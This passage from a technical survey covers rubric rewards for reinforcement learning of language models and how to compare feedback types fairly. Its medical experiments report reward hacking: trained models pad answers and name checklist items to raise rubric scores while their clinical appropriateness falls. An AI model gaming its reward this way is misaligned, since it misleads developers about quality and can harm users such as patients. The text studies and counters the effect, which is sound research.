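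A gate makes the judge's verdict on one criterion decisive, so an error in that verdict does more harm. If every answer in a group fails an essential criterion, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Two related methods apply the same principle to prohibited behaviour. *CARE* (2026) reduces the whole reward to zero if an answer breaks any of its rules against known exploits, and *V-Rubrics* (2026) withdraws credit from answers with a listed pitfall.

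Yu and colleagues compared their full rubric method with an outcome reward, which is given only for correct final answers. On 15 benchmarks of questions about images, the untrained model averaged 73.5. With three different training sets, the outcome reward gave averages of 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and the rubric method gave 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. Programs checked the fixed-form answers and GPT-4o-mini judged the rest, so the higher averages are evidence of better answers and not just a smaller gap between scores. The gate was only one part of the method, and the experiment did not isolate its effect. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint using the same 15 benchmarks.

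*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of adding up scores on separate criteria, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical rubrics. *Coverage* is the model's score on criteria specific to each question. *Appropriateness* is its score on broader criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in other advice. Training on a weighted sum of criterion scores raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

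Developers could have seen this incentive before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, replaces the checklist with two to five *protocol-level* criteria, each covering one phase of a task. For urgent medical questions, the phases might be ruling out dangers, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer gets credit for a phase only if it meets all the requirements:

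$$R=\frac{\sum_g W_g\prod_{i\in g}q_i}{\sum_g W_g},$$

where $W_g$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $g$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If an answer meets two of a group's three criteria, the group earns nothing. In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

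| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counting three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, with one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

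Tripling the weights on critical criteria didn't help, and neither did shortening the answers by 42%. Grouping the criteria and using a single overall score both helped, so at least part of the damage came from rewarding each criterion separately. The outcome changed even though the criteria stayed the same, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar decline to incomplete rubrics. In medicine, an overall score from a judge that had read the checklist worked as well as the protocol-level rubrics and was simpler. In science, the protocol-level rubrics recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

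None of these remedies brought appropriateness back to its starting level. Protocol-level rubrics made the drop smaller, but the untrained model still scored much higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave all the scores in the table, and it agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another. When two AI judges compared answers without a rubric, they disagreed about whether the model trained with protocol-level rubrics was better than the untrained one, and no people made that comparison.

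Another copy of the model did better without reinforcement learning, by learning to imitate example answers, each the highest-scoring of six on a rubric. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness, and its coverage was about as high as with protocol-level rubrics. Some of the gain may have come from the model that wrote the examples, and accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. Like a process reward model, a rubric may be safer for choosing among answers than for reinforcement learning.

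*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equal weights may also have unequal effects when a judge gives each criterion a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, the first affects the reward four times as much. Developers should compare the judge's scores for answers that do and don't meet each criterion before adjusting the weights.

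### When training runs too long

The easiest remedy is to keep an earlier checkpoint, but this works only if quality rises before it falls. In one repeat of the weighted-sum training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 updates, and most of the damage had happened by the time the first checkpoint was saved.

*Rubric Dropout* tests a way to slow the decline. At every update, the method hides a random share of the criteria and calculates the reward from the rest:

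$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k},$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ stays and 0 if it is hidden. All answers to a prompt share the same hidden criteria at each update. Otherwise an answer could score higher only because the method had hidden a criterion that it failed.

Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. The researchers offer this as intuition, not an established explanation of their results.

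They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, scored answers on outside benchmarks. "Late" is the average from updates 400 to 600, and "gap" is how much higher the training judge's scores were in that period.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine: best | Late | Gap | Science: best | Late | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
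| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

With dropout, the gap shrank and the stronger judge's scores late in training rose, but its best scores barely changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science. Dropout therefore mainly protects a developer who trains for too long. In science, stopping ordinary training at its best checkpoint gave a score of 67.5, ten points more than continuing with dropout. That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because the best checkpoint's score is the highest of many on the same test.

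The medical gains are uncertain. With a 4-billion-parameter model, hiding half the criteria raised the late score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored only 23.1. Most other results come from single runs, and no humans judged the answers. For the larger medical model, hiding 60% of the criteria worked slightly worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

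Dropout also works less well when a rubric has overlapping criteria. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%. In the reported comparisons, the stronger judge's late scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with block dropout than with ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain came from the unstable medical setting, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

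In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) change the training target by adding criteria in stages. In their story-writing experiments, they started with one criterion and added another every 100 updates. The newest criterion got half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest. They chose the 100-update interval because, when they trained on a single criterion, overall story quality peaked at around 100 updates and then declined while the score on that criterion kept rising.

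This is the only remedy here with a reported human test. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's to the original's 70.5% of the time. That is good evidence of improvement, but the annotators did not compare the method with ordinary rubric training. In that comparison, judged by GPT-5.2, the new method's stories won 71.4% of the time. Much of the advantage may come from another change, comparing answers in pairs instead of scoring each one. Pairwise training without the stages beat the original model 69.6% of the time on the same benchmark, compared with 73.9% for the full method. When Motwani and colleagues used dropout with ordinary scoring, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one story benchmark and fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

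A stronger KL penalty did little more than prevent the policy from learning. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong penalty restored appropriateness only by returning the model nearly to its untrained state, which also removed the gain in coverage. When Motwani and colleagues added a penalty to their method, its win rate against the original model fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, about chance. AI judges made both assessments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, and these results give little reason to prefer the penalty to early stopping.

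Developers could also use the rubric early in training and then return to a holistic or outcome reward. Fading out the process reward worked for the film-trailer editor, but nobody seems to have tested the same switch with rubrics. The medical results for a single overall score are encouraging, although that model used the score from the beginning rather than switching to it.

When a task has a correct answer, training can give rubric credit only to responses that reach it, as *LongTraceRL* (2026) does throughout training. Its models answer questions about long texts, and their average score on held-out benchmarks was slightly higher with this condition (59.0) than without it (57.1). Without the condition, wrong answers also earned rubric credit, so the combined training reward ended up higher even though the model earned less for correct answers and met fewer of the rubric's criteria.

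## Comparing types of feedback fairly

Several of the experiments above can't show whether one type of feedback works better than another, because the feedback was not the only difference. Lightman and colleagues' two reward models learned from very different amounts of data, and Wu and colleagues' two toxicity rewards came with different KL penalties. A fair comparison keeps the prompts, outputs, annotators, spending, optimiser and amount of optimisation the same.

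### What to hold equal

If one group of annotators rates answers about train times and another compares answers about medicine, the ratings will probably give better results on any test about train times. Both groups therefore need the same prompts. They also need to judge the same answers, because some are much easier to judge than others. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, for example, annotators make more mistakes when the two answers are closer in quality.

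*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) simulated annotators of this kind. It ranked ten answers to each prompt and built training pairs from either the two middle answers or the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often couldn't pick out better answers at all, while those trained on the best-and-worst pairs worked well. Randomly drawn pairs were about as close in quality as the middle ones. A study that collected ratings on varied answers and preferences on random pairs could therefore make preferences look useless.

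Differences in annotators' expertise can make one type of feedback look better than it is. The experts in Kocmi and colleagues' comparison marked about six times as many translation errors as another group using the same scheme. If the experts had marked errors while the other group gave preferences, the effect of their skill would have been mistaken for an advantage of error marking. Even when two training methods use the same preference labels, the number of wrong labels can change which method does better. Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry loss with a simpler classifier that learns whether each answer won or lost. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier did better when more were.

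Researchers often compare types of feedback using the same number of items for each. This makes it easy to overlook spending, and it favours whichever type takes longest per item.

The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm can affect results more than the type of feedback. *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained the same starting model with two algorithms, keeping the reward model and prompts the same. The policy scored 58.6 on Arena-Hard with PPO and 85.0 with REINFORCE, which sampled four answers per prompt. If a study had used PPO for one type of feedback and REINFORCE for another, most of the difference in scores would have come from the algorithms.

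The amount of optimisation can also reverse which type of feedback does better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a best-of-$n$ curve that gives quality as $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the distance from the starting policy. For example, if one type of feedback had $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ and another had $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.1$, the first would give higher quality below $d=2$ and the second would give higher quality above it.

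| Distance $d$ | Quality with feedback X | Quality with feedback Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

One type of feedback can perform better after a short training run and another after a long one. Giving both the same number of updates doesn't solve this, because dense rewards may move the policy further with each update. It is better to plot performance over training for both types and compare them at their best checkpoints, with each checkpoint chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another.

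### Ratings, preferences and written reasons

Of the studies here, *HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to a matched comparison of human ratings and preferences. Its best reward model led the public RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024, when the paper came out. The scores are now dated, but the design is still instructive. Annotators rated both answers to a prompt on five attributes, then recorded whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other and explained why. Three to five people judged most pairs.

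Wang and colleagues tried several ways of using the strength of a preference. The most successful multiplied the usual loss by the strength $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$\mathcal{L}=-m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

An alternative loss put $r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m$ inside the $\sigma$, which required the scores to differ by more when the preference was stronger. Suppose people called one answer much better than another ($m=3$) and the reward model scores it higher by 1. The loss multiplied by $m$ is 0.94, while the alternative loss is 2.13, which is a heavy penalty for a correct ranking.

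Every reward model started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and was tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model picks the better of two answers. The score averages accuracy over four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

| Human feedback used in training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Overall helpfulness rating | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
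| Preference without strength | 91.5 |
| Preference with strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness rating, then preference with strength | 93.7 |
| Written justification and choice | 88.1 |
| Choice alone, written as text | 90.0 |

With this many tasks, each score has a margin of error of about one point, so ratings and preferences that included strength were effectively tied. A researcher who ignored the strength of the preferences would have seen ratings ahead by 1.5 points and might have wrongly concluded that ratings work better.

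Rating five attributes brought no benefit over rating helpfulness alone on RewardBench. This is stronger evidence than the small gap suggests, because the researchers searched for the attribute weights that scored best on that same benchmark. But RewardBench tests only whether a model can pick the better answer overall, so a developer who wants to know whether an answer is correct but verbose still needs the separate ratings.

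Combining ratings and preferences scored highest, at 93.7. As a control, the researchers converted the ratings into preferences and used those for the second stage of training. This scored 92.9, no better than before that stage, so the combination's gain seems to come from information in the preferences that the ratings lacked. But annotators had to provide both kinds of feedback, so the result doesn't show that combining them is the best use of a fixed budget.

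The last two rows cover a different kind of reward model, which reads both answers and writes out its verdict. It was less accurate when trained to write people's reasons before the verdict than when trained on the verdict alone. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks with free-form explanations. The result may also depend on the training method, since the judge described earlier, which received extra reward when its criticisms matched a person's, became more accurate.

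Even this comparison was not fully matched. The ratings covered about 10,000 prompts, while the preference models trained on 6,766 pairs, because the researchers had removed pairs on which annotators disagreed or had no clear preference. The rating models trained for two passes over their data and the preference models for one, because a second pass made the preference models worse. For each method, the researchers also reported results from the learning rate and checkpoint that scored best on RewardBench, which inflates all the scores somewhat.

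The order of the questions also matters. People gave their ratings first, so they had already examined the answers closely when they stated a preference. A quick choice without the ratings would cost less and might be less accurate. The experiment therefore compares ratings and preferences based on the same careful reading, and provides little evidence of what each would be worth if collected separately.

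RewardBench also tests reward models, not the policies trained with them. A small additional experiment trained policies directly on preferences and tested them on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard. Both tests use language models as judges. The policy trained on the collected preferences scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval and 52.8 on Arena-Hard, while the one trained on preferences converted from ratings scored 32.6 and 47.7. The comparison put ratings at a disadvantage, because conversion discards some of the information in them. Before this training, the model scored 38.1 and 55.7, so even the collected preferences improved only its AlpacaEval score.

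### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, followed the comparison through to trained behaviour, with simulated feedback on simulated tasks. Their ten tasks included making robots run or swim, sweeping an object into a hole with a robot arm, and driving on a motorway. Each task had a known true reward, from which they generated six kinds of feedback:

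- **Ratings:** a score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour.
- **Comparisons:** which of two stretches is better.
- **Demonstrations:** an example from an expert policy.
- **Corrections:** a better version of a particular stretch.
- **Descriptions:** a value for a group of similar situations and actions.
- **Descriptive preferences:** which of two such groups is better.

Each type of feedback had 10,000 items. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each type, then used the same algorithm to train agents, and repeated the process with five datasets and random seeds.

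Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best on the swimming task. On three tasks, agents trained on some types of feedback matched the expert. On others, including swimming, agents trained on any type of feedback did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

To imitate human error, Metz and colleagues added noise to the rewards behind the feedback, at comparable levels for each type. Most of the resulting mistakes were in comparisons between similar stretches of behavior, where people would probably make mistakes too. The noise affected descriptions least, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward. Moderate noise occasionally improved the agents, especially with corrections, even though it made the reward models less accurate.

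That odd result fits a broader finding that the correlation between a reward model's scores and the true reward barely predicted how well the agent did. On one walking task, the reward models tracked the true reward closely, but the agents performed poorly. On a humanoid task, a reward model trained on demonstrations had a low correlation with the true reward but still produced nearly expert agents. A ranking of feedback types by reward-model accuracy, such as the one from RewardBench, may therefore not hold for the models trained with those reward models.

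The better results from descriptions come with large qualifications. Equal numbers of descriptions and ratings don't take equal effort to produce. Each description was an average of true rewards over a whole group of situations, which no annotator could supply in a few seconds. The descriptions also assigned values to single moments, whereas each rating gave one number to as many as 50 steps. The descriptions were therefore both denser and different in content, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each advantage contributed. The experiment included no human raters or language models.

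Combining all six types of feedback did not reliably help either. Averaging their reward models worked as well as the best single type on one running task, but no better than the average single type on a walking task.

### When comparing beats scoring

People often find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to score each one. Comparisons also remove the effect of an annotator's harshness, which lowers both scores in a pair. But a comparison contains less information than two scores, so it is more useful only if its lower noise makes up for that.

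Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, studied this trade-off by randomly assigning online workers to score items or compare them. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives fuller results. To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers converted the scores into comparisons and counted how often each method put two items in the wrong order.

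| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |

Comparing items was more accurate than scoring them on all five tasks with known answers. Advertising tag-lines had no known answers, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed, which was slightly less when scoring (42%) than when comparing (44%). The times are for a whole set of items, and each comparison covers two, so a single comparison isn't necessarily quicker than a single score.

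Fewer mistakes per answer don't guarantee better estimates, because a score can also show how far apart two items are. Shah and colleagues therefore derived the error that remains after combining many answers. If $n$ scores are spread evenly over $d$ items, and each score has noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the average squared error per item is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

For comparisons, they assumed that a person compares the two true qualities after adding noise $\sigma_o$ to the difference. In the worst case, the best possible method then has an error between

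$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

Here $\kappa=\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\big(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and all qualities lie between $-B$ and $B$. Both errors shrink in proportion to $d/n$, so once there are enough answers, collecting more data of both kinds won't change which method is better. That depends on the noise and the range of qualities.

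The limits are too far apart to show which method is better in most real cases. Since $\kappa$ is at most 0.25, the formulas guarantee that comparing is better only if scoring is at least nine times as noisy, and that scoring is better only if its noise is less than about a seventieth of comparing's noise. In practice, Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

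The researchers also combined the answers of five workers at a time on three of the tasks. Comparisons gave clearly better estimates of distances (an average squared error of 0.168 against 0.330) and somewhat better estimates of pitch (0.444 against 0.508). The estimates of spelling mistakes were about equally good, and workers had made almost the same number of errors with both methods on that task. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks, and ordering is most of what a reward model needs to do. But these tasks had simple numerical answers, and none of the experiments trained a reward model.

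### Ruling out possible rewards

We can also compare types of feedback by how many possible rewards remain consistent with each. Suppose a person's reward is $w_1$ times an answer's accuracy plus $w_2$ times its brevity. If they prefer an answer that is two units more accurate and one unit less brief than another, then $2w_1-w_2$ must be at least 0. That rules out every pair of weights in which brevity counts more than twice as much as accuracy. A person who demonstrates the best of four possible answers gives three such inequalities, because the demonstrated answer must be at least as good as each of the others.

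Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared how much different types of feedback on sequences of actions narrow the set of possible reward functions. With only five pieces of feedback of each type, demonstrations narrowed it most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops, in which a person interrupts the agent. Demonstrations show only which behaviour is best, while enough comparisons can also rank the second-best against the third. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right if one used little feedback and the other used a lot.

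The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never makes a mistake, and they don't cover ratings or written comments. But they show a limit that no type of feedback can overcome. If all the answers that people judge are equally polite, no number of judgements can reveal how much politeness counts toward the reward. Larian and colleagues proved more generally that even unlimited feedback in a single environment may leave several rewards possible.

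Their experiments in small grid worlds also show how much the choice of items matters. When an algorithm picked the most informative layouts and questions, every type of feedback led to perfect behaviour on new layouts in the simpler world. When the items were random, every type did worse. In a world with lava, random emergency stops beat random comparisons, because stops tended to happen just before the agent entered the lava, while two random routes seldom differed in whether they touched it. A researcher can therefore make almost any type of feedback come out best by selecting its items carefully and choosing the items for other types at random.

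### What a fixed budget buys

The annotation times that Collins and colleagues published for pairs of images show how much equal spending changes the size of a dataset. With 60,000 seconds of annotators' time, or 16 hours and 40 minutes, a developer can buy:

| Judgements of each pair | Seconds per pair | Pairs judged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 52.7 | 1,138 |
| Overall preference, photorealistic, visually compelling | 88.3 | 679 |
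| Overall preference and all eight attributes | 239.1 | 250 |

The most detailed option yields 2,250 judgements, almost twice as many as overall preferences alone, but they cover less than a quarter as many pairs. If the developer compared reward models trained on 250 pairs each, collecting the overall preferences would use only 22% of the budget. Detailed feedback might produce the better model in that comparison even if overall preferences would produce a better one with the full budget.

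If the reward model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, as in the formulas for scoring and comparing, 250 detailed pairs match 1,138 simple ones only if asking about the attributes cuts the squared error per pair to about 22% of its level for simple pairs. Asking about two attributes is less risky, because the error needs to fall only to 60%. That option makes sense if a pilot has already shown which two attributes matter.

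The times come from separate tasks, so they may exaggerate how much longer detailed feedback takes. Someone who has just compared two images overall doesn't need to look at them again for each attribute. If a single form halved the time for the eight attributes, the budget would cover 411 pairs. Detailed feedback also isn't always slower, since marking errors took about as long per question as giving preferences in Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment. Developers should therefore use times from their own pilot, and add the cost of training annotators, writing the criteria and checking the labels.

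### Separating density from content

Even at equal cost, a comparison between holistic feedback and dense rewards for named criteria changes two things at once. Four training arms can separate them:

- **Holistic:** a reward model trained on overall judgements gives one reward at the end of each answer.
- **Redistributed:** the same reward model's score is spread over the answer, for example by paying each sentence the change it makes to the score.
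- **Criteria at the end:** annotators judge named criteria, and the policy receives one combined score per answer.
- **Criteria throughout:** the policy receives the same combined score in pieces, at the places where the answer meets or fails each criterion.

To keep the target the same, each dense arm's rewards must add up to the single reward in the matching arm, apart from a constant for each prompt. The answer about the 9:40 train earned 5 of 15 points on its rubric, so with criteria at the end, it receives 0.33 after the last word. With criteria throughout, it might receive 0.13 when the second sum completes the working and 0.20 when it adds the walk.

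Suppose each arm is trained five times, and the table shows the average percentage of correct verdicts on new questions. The numbers are invented.

| | One reward per answer | Rewards throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | 54 | 57 |
| Named criteria | 60 | 66 |

Naming criteria helped more here than giving rewards more often. Naming criteria added 6 points with one reward per answer and 9 with rewards throughout, an average of 7.5. Giving rewards throughout added 3 points with overall judgements and 6 with criteria, an average of 4.5. Comparing only one overall judgement per answer with criteria-based rewards throughout would show a gain of 12 points, but not which change caused it.

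The extra 3 points from combining density with criteria may be luck. If repeated runs of the same arm vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the two averages have a margin of error of about 1.9 points, but the extra benefit of the combination has a margin of about 3.8. A researcher couldn't estimate these margins from a single run per arm. Each repeat should retrain the reward model, since the results of that step also vary by chance.

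All four arms need the same starting policy, prompts, optimiser, number of settings tried and annotation budget. An equal budget may mean many overall judgements in two arms and fewer criterion judgements in the other two. If marking where each criterion applies takes extra time, the fair way to treat the criteria arm that gives its reward at the end depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher studying density should give both criteria arms the same labels. A developer deciding what to buy should skip the locations in the end-reward arm and use the saved time to label more answers.

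The researcher should then run the checks described earlier on each arm's checkpoints, including measures of qualities that no arm rewarded. The researcher should choose the main measure before training, because with four arms and half a dozen measures, almost any arm can come first on at least one measure.

A fifth arm would test whether the location of the rewards matters. It would split the criteria score into the same number of rewards but give them at random places in the answer. If it did as well as the criteria-throughout arm, the benefit of dense rewards would come from their frequency alone, and annotators could stop marking where each fault occurs.
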